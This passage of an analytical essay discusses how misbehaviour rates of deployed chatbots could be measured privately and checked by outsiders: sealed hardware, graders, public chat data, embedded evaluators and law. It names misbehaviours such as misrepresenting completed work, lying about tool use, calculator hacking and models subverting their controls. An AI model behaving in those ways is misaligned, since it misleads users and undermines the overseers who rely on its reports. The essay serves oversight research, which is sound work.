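Attestation also depends on the chip maker's honesty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer that cooperated with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. Nothing in the design would reveal the fake. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not conspire.

That assumption is reasonable when Google runs AMD processors. It would be harder to defend for the faster hardware Google hopes to use, which includes its own TPU chips. Users would then depend on Google both to operate the system and to make part of the hardware meant to limit what Google can do.

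### Grading without reading the flagged cases

The safest way to correct a grader's false positives is for people to read the replies it flags. They cannot do this in a sealed system, which may be a more serious obstacle to measuring rare misbehavior than noise or hardware attacks. With the false-positive rate of 0.1% used earlier, the grader would flag 109 of every 100,000 replies when only 10 contain misbehavior, and nobody could check which of the 109 were false positives.

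A better grader would help. Google's production system runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and Tandon says speed and memory are significant obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 used GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's leading models at the time. A small model may be good enough to tell a business meeting from a shopping list, but deciding whether a reply misrepresents a search result is much harder.

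The developer could also run two different graders in the TEE and count only the replies that both flag. If each catches 90% of real cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 8.1 real cases and 0.1 false ones per 100,000 replies. If they make the same mistakes, all 100 false flags will remain. The developer would see a high count but could not tell whether the flagged replies were real cases or harmless ones that both graders got wrong.

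To learn more, the developer could test the graders on public or donated conversations, although their error rates may differ on private ones. It could also ask affected users for permission to read the flagged conversation. The phone could display this request automatically, so that the developer would learn who was affected only if the person agreed. The people who agree may not be typical, but checking even a few dozen of their conversations would show whether most flags are false.

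Finding the cause of a problem is also harder. A developer who learns that 2% of summaries contain unsupported claims will want to know whether they involve names, numbers or particular accents. Each new question uses more of the privacy budget or requires new uploads, since the access policy limits how often programs can use existing uploads.

### Chatbots that run on the developer's servers

Recorder is a favorable case because the app creates its transcripts and summaries on the phone. Google does not need to receive them to provide the service, so sealing them during analysis keeps them from Google. A masked report from each phone would do little to protect ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's servers already have their conversations.

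A hosted service could use a TEE to restrict how its logs are used later. After answering a user, the service could encrypt the stored conversation with a key that only approved graders can obtain, then delete the readable copy. Analysts could then measure misbehavior without access to the text, and someone who stole the logs could not read them.

Users would still have to trust the developer to delete the readable copy. Attestation can prove which program is running inside a TEE, but it can't rule out another copy of the conversation outside it. The developer would also lose abilities it probably wants to keep, such as investigating a dangerous account. Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections for this purpose.

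### Services whose operators cannot read chats

Some companies now run the AI model itself in sealed hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple requires that the servers keep nothing about a request after answering it ("stateless computation") and that staff have no special access. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that WhatsApp's Private Processing uses a TEE for optional AI features.

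In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp, which uses Private Processing for conversations with its AI assistant. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), Meta says it cannot access these conversations, and by default they disappear without being saved. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that until then, the operators of all major AI chatbots could read users' conversations.

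In such a service, the grader has to run inside the sealed system before the conversation disappears. Apple's design already has a narrow channel through which a count could leave. Gruber (2024) quotes the company's statement that "only pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics can leave the node" (a node is one of the servers). A noisy weekly count of replies flagged for each of 20 behaviors would fit that description, but a sample of the replies would not.

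Large graders are feasible here because the hardware already runs large models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centers that uses Nvidia graphics processors and Intel's TEEs. Sealed hardware therefore doesn't limit graders to small models like the one Recorder currently uses. But grading every reply could take as much computation as writing it, so the operator would probably grade a random sample.

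Other methods of measurement stop working when the service keeps no conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, for example, replays old chats with a new model. The operator could instead have the new model answer a sample of live requests in the background, grade both models' replies and discard them, but only while each request was still in memory. If someone later thought of a new kind of misbehavior, the operator could count it only from that day on and could not check whether an earlier model had behaved the same way.

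The operator also can't link one user's conversations on the server, so it can measure a rate per turn or per conversation but not the share of users affected. To measure that share, the phone could receive the grade with each reply, keep a private tally for the week and send a single yes or no, indicating whether the user was affected, through secure aggregation. Anthropic's researchers could not obtain this figure with Clio, which studied conversations one at a time.

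Developers will probably still want readable examples from volunteers, like those Apple requests from Siri AI users, to combine with sealed counts of how common each failure is among everyone else.

Private modes make this combination more important because they also change which conversations remain in the ordinary data. If people move their most sensitive conversations to Incognito Chat and Meta measures misbehavior only in its other chats, the published rate could fall even if the model has not improved.

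## Can outsiders check a published misbehavior rate?

Outsiders can check a published misbehavior rate only roughly. Using public conversations, they can usually estimate a chatbot's real rates to within a factor of about ten, which is close enough to expose a large understatement but not a small one. A closer check requires access to the developer's traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, but the evaluators' announced tasks mostly concern other questions.

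A published rate is hard for outsiders to check because the developer holds the conversations, chooses the sample, writes the grader's instructions and publishes the result. It can lower the figure at several of these steps without stating anything false. Suppose the true rate is 18 per 100,000 turns. Leaving out business accounts and temporary chats might lower the measured rate to 10, and telling the grader to flag only unmistakable cases might then lower it to 5. There can be good reasons for both choices, but a reader who sees only the final rate cannot tell how much each one lowered it.

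Privacy is a good reason not to give outsiders the conversations, but a developer can publish its full grading instructions, the share of traffic it excluded and its grader's error rates without revealing anything about a user. Williams and colleagues give the dates and sizes of their samples and a short description of each behavior. They do not give the share of ChatGPT traffic they excluded or their graders' error rates, and an outsider would need both to judge the published figures.

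### Public chats as a substitute

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could estimate misbehavior rates without private traffic. Both work on Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model. They ran it on about 100,000 conversations from the public dataset WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. Because they work at OpenAI, they could compare the results with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

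Their blog post covers five models and 19 behaviors. Williams and colleagues tested three of those models, so the two sets of figures differ.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Average error for mainly deceptive behaviors, if the grader reads the model's reasoning | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
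| The same, if the grader cannot read it | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.0 |
| Comparing models on one behavior | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

Across all behaviors, the three-model test had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In the five-model test, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

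If a developer publishes a rate of 10 per 100,000 and an outsider measures 30 on WildChat, the outsider has learned little, because these errors are often threefold. A measurement of 200 would be a strong reason to question the published rate. Grading more WildChat conversations would not help much, because with 100,000 of them the sampling error at a rate of 10 per 100,000 is about 32%, already much less than the typical error from using old public chats in place of current traffic.

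#### Tools and hidden reasoning

WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in real use, even though the conversations are older than the model. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors they consider most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, than for the other behaviors. The six are fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, promising background work and calculator hacking.

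A few extreme misses probably account for most of that factor, since only about one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of 11. The weakness is still serious because public chats are least reliable for the misbehavior that OpenAI's graders flag most often. At the rates OpenAI observed for GPT-5.4, these six behaviors produced about three quarters of all flags in the 20 categories it tracked.

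This may be because the conversations contain little of the browsing, file editing and long tasks that people now give to AI models. About 67% of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's definition of a fabricated fact depends on that reasoning, so an outside grader cannot apply it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error only modestly in both tests, and the difference was not statistically significant in the three-model test. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one behavior, concealed uncertainty.

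A real outsider would probably do worse than OpenAI's researchers did in either test. The researchers used the company's own graders and ran the models with the same safeguards as in ChatGPT. An outsider would have to write new graders and might reach the model only through the developer interface, which lacks ChatGPT's standing instructions.

The tests also can't show that OpenAI's published rates are right, because they use those rates as the standard. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may predict misbehavior rates better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because its conversations come from people using earlier ChatGPT models. Other developers could check this by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

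#### Ranking models from different companies

Developers can't share private conversations with each other, so a public dataset is one of the few ways to compare their models on the same realistic requests. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts from one such dataset, WildChat. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behavior, without using a fixed list of categories.

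The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 came out in the same order. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behavior in dangerous situations. Another is that common flaws, such as hallucination or poor judgment about when to refuse, dominate both scores.

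The second explanation seems more likely. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about once in a sample of 10,000, too rarely to affect the ranking. Newer models also tended to score better on both measures, which would produce some agreement even if the two tests had little else in common. The ranking is therefore useful for judging everyday reliability but provides little evidence about rare, severe failures.

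Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. When they switched to a judge based on o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check would not reveal a preference that the company's models share. Because the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the comparison with judges from other companies.

### Consent and bias in donated chats

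WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations released, but people who know strangers will read a chat may leave out their most sensitive questions.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's real conversations concern mental health, and the model gives an unsafe reply in 100 of every 100,000 of these conversations and never in others. The overall rate is then 5 per 100,000 conversations. If users who donate their conversations for outside study raise the subject in only 1% of them, the donated data will show a rate of 1 per 100,000. The developer could publish each topic's share of real traffic, with noise added. An outsider could then weight the donated conversations to match those shares and recover the rate of 5 per 100,000. The correction fails if donors also ask milder questions about mental health than other users do.

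A donor's consent has limits, too. Someone who describes a quarrel with a former husband can't consent on his behalf. A donor can't effectively withdraw a conversation after others have copied the dataset. WildChat's users also decided to take part before the AI methods that Lermen and colleagues used in 2026 to identify pseudonymous authors were available.

Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public datasets with long conversations, tool use and several sessions per user. They also suggest that developers test such datasets against private traffic, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public data. Agent sessions will be harder to collect than chats, because they often contain an employer's code or a client's files, which the user may have no right to donate.

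Outside researchers could instead recruit a paid panel of users, much as television ratings companies recruit households. If 2,000 people each contributed 50 turns a week, the panel would supply 100,000 turns a week, including about 10 cases of a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns. The researchers would get current replies from the product people use, without asking the developer for its logs. They could keep the text private and publish only the rates. People who accept payment would still differ from people who refuse, but inviting people at random would reduce the bias.

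### Forecasts registered in advance

A developer can make its claims easier to check by publicly registering a forecast before it knows the outcome. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, and the record shows how much changes made after the forecast can matter. Williams and colleagues report three versions of their comparison between Deployment Simulation and the deliberately hard test prompts.

| Version | p-value |
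|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release, in March | 0.135 |
| Improved forecasts, filed in April before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after correcting errors | 0.047 |

The original forecasts gave no significant result, the improved ones gave a strong one, and the corrected analysis was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Without a public record, a developer with three such results could publish only the most flattering one. The team published all three and explained the changes.

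Registering a prediction proves what the developer predicted and when, but not that the observed rate is accurate, because the developer also measures that rate, using the same graders it used for the prediction. To check the rate, someone else would have to count the cases of misbehavior after release, preferably with a grader the developer did not choose.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator with access to the developer's systems could make that count. Suppose the developer has published a rate of 10 per 100,000. The evaluator would draw a new random sample of 100,000 turns, run an independent grader on it and read the flagged replies, about 109 with the grader from the earlier example. If 30 of them were real cases, chance could not explain the difference from the published rate. Users would lose some privacy, because one more person would read about a hundred conversations,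 under the same confidentiality rules as employees.

Both large developers have started programs of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was working with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

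None of the announced projects counts misbehavior in users' conversations. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems among the things assessors may see. The statement does not mention user traffic, and it describes the first assessments as focusing on models during training and internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

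Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to an outside check. In a six-week review, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They may find that the evaluations miss some kinds of deception, which would cast doubt on published rates that rely on similar graders. But they would need real traffic to measure how wrong those rates are.

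The choice of projects is understandable, because a model that sabotages its developer could do far more damage than one that invents a citation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the policy research organization GovAI, also prioritizes risks from AI use inside the developer. It recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. The same arrangements would suit misbehavior rates, which can change from week to week.

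#### What evaluators may publish

Outsiders can use an evaluator's report only if the evaluator is free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers, so user privacy was not the obstacle. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

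Apollo Research has similar terms with OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules would restrict a report on misbehavior rates less than most other findings. For example, evaluators could report that they counted 30 cases per 100,000 where the company had published 10, without revealing any training method.

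Critics doubt that the access is deep enough. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow tasks and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the Deployment Simulation paper and one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said the company was retreating from its promise of employee-like access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

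An evaluator who depends on the developer for money or continued access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if the contract allows full publication. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

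### Approved questions and attested code

An outside group could also write the grading instructions, have the developer run them on its traffic, and receive only a noisy count. This would take the choice of grader away from the developer without showing anyone a conversation. Anthropic tried something similar in its 2026 pilot, in which three research groups wrote questions for Clio, but the pilot used Clio's privacy protections instead of differential privacy.

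Outsiders can ask only a limited number of questions because all the questions draw on the same privacy budget. Suppose a developer offers outsiders a sample of 700,000 turns, one per user, with a total ε of 1. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns would appear about 70 times in the sample.

| Questions sharing the budget | Privacy noise in each count | Total error for an expected count of 70 |
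|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 10 | 14 | 23% |
| 100 | 141 | 202% |

Outsiders could check a developer's most important claims with ten good questions, but asking a hundred would make the answers useless for a behavior this rare. Someone also has to decide whose questions to run, and if that is the developer, it can reject the awkward ones.

The group would still have to trust that the developer ran the grader as written. Attested code can remove that need if the hardware is secure, but it can't show whether the grader labels replies correctly.

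Attestation also doesn't show whether the developer fed the program all of its traffic. Even a program that works correctly will report a low rate if it receives only the harmless conversations. To make such omissions harder, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's encrypted conversations and then let an outsider choose the random sample. The developer could not remove a conversation afterwards without changing the fingerprint.

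Conversations could still be left out from the start, but users could help detect this if the system let them check that their own were included. If 5% were missing at random, 100 users who each checked one conversation would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The check would have to reveal nothing about other people's conversations.

### What the law requires

Existing AI laws mainly require developers to assess severe risks and report incidents, but do not require them to publish misbehavior rates. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance,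 adds detail on incident reports, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

Incident reports can't replace rates. If a service with a billion turns a day fabricated facts at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, it would produce about 3.2 million fabrications a day, and perhaps none would qualify as a serious incident. A count of incidents also has no denominator, and ten incidents among a million users is a higher rate than ten among a billion.

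Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. A legal duty to host evaluators would make it harder for a company to end their access after an unwelcome finding. But it would help outsiders check misbehavior rates only if the evaluators could draw their own samples of user traffic and publish the counts.

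It is uncertain whether Congress will pass such a law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US AI legislation has largely stalled. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, and their party takes control of both houses in January 2027, but the White House may resist. Until a law requires access, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements they negotiate with the companies they assess.
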